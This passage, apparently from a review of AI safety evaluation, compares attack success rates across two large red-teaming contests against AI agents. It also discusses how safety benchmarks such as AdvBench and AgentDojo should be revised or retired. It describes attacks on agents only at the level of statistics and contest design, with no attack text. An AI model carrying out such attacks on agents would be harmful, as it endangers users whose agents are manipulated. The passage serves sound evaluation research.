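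The first contest reported an overall success rate of 12.7%, but that is a share of user sessions. Dividing its successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%, nearly the same as the second contest's 3.2% (8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts). Even these per-attempt rates are not a fair measure of whether agents became safer, because the scenarios, models and definition of success all changed.

Comparisons within one contest also have problems, because participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* nevertheless argues that contests are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan shares each company's data with that company and keeps most of the attacks from the public. Withholding the attacks limits misuse, but most researchers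 then have to ask Gray Swan to run the full test.

Contests are better at finding new attacks than new harms, because participants try to cause outcomes that the organisers have chosen. Gaikwad's objection to automated attackers therefore partly applies to contests too. Contests cover more harms when the organisers write new scenarios, and several companies whose models were being tested helped write the scenarios for the second contest.

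### When a benchmark should expire

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found no agreed rules for retiring a benchmark. Benchmarks usually have no equivalent of the version numbers and notices that tell users of a software library when a release is out of date, so researchers may keep citing a benchmark long after its developers have moved on.

Different people decide for their own purposes whether to stop using a benchmark. A developer can stop maintaining it, a company can drop it from its reports, and reviewers can stop accepting it as evidence. The developer may be badly placed to judge. One of the five developers told Li and colleagues that updates would require new data that was hard to get in their field.

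Li and colleagues want universities and companies to agree on conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark. These could include scores too high to separate models, a change in what people consider harmful, or a growing gap between the test questions and what users ask. The conditions are sensible, but a benchmark that no longer works for one purpose can still be useful for another. The leading models may all score too well on AdvBench for it to distinguish them, yet it may still show that fine-tuning has damaged a small model.

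Retiring a test also makes it harder to compare new models with older ones. If a model scores 10% on last year's benchmark and its successor scores 20% on this year's, nobody can tell from those scores whether the successor is worse or the test is harder. Running both models on both versions would help, if the older model is still available. The AgentDojo scores suggest that developers would need to do this with several models, because a new version can affect each model's score differently.

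Developers can also keep the old cases as a fixed core and report the new ones separately. The core would keep new results comparable with earlier ones and provide the kind of precise, stable task that Rando and colleagues want for scientific work. The new cases could change as often as necessary. Running both sets takes more resources, and the core becomes less informative as companies train on it.
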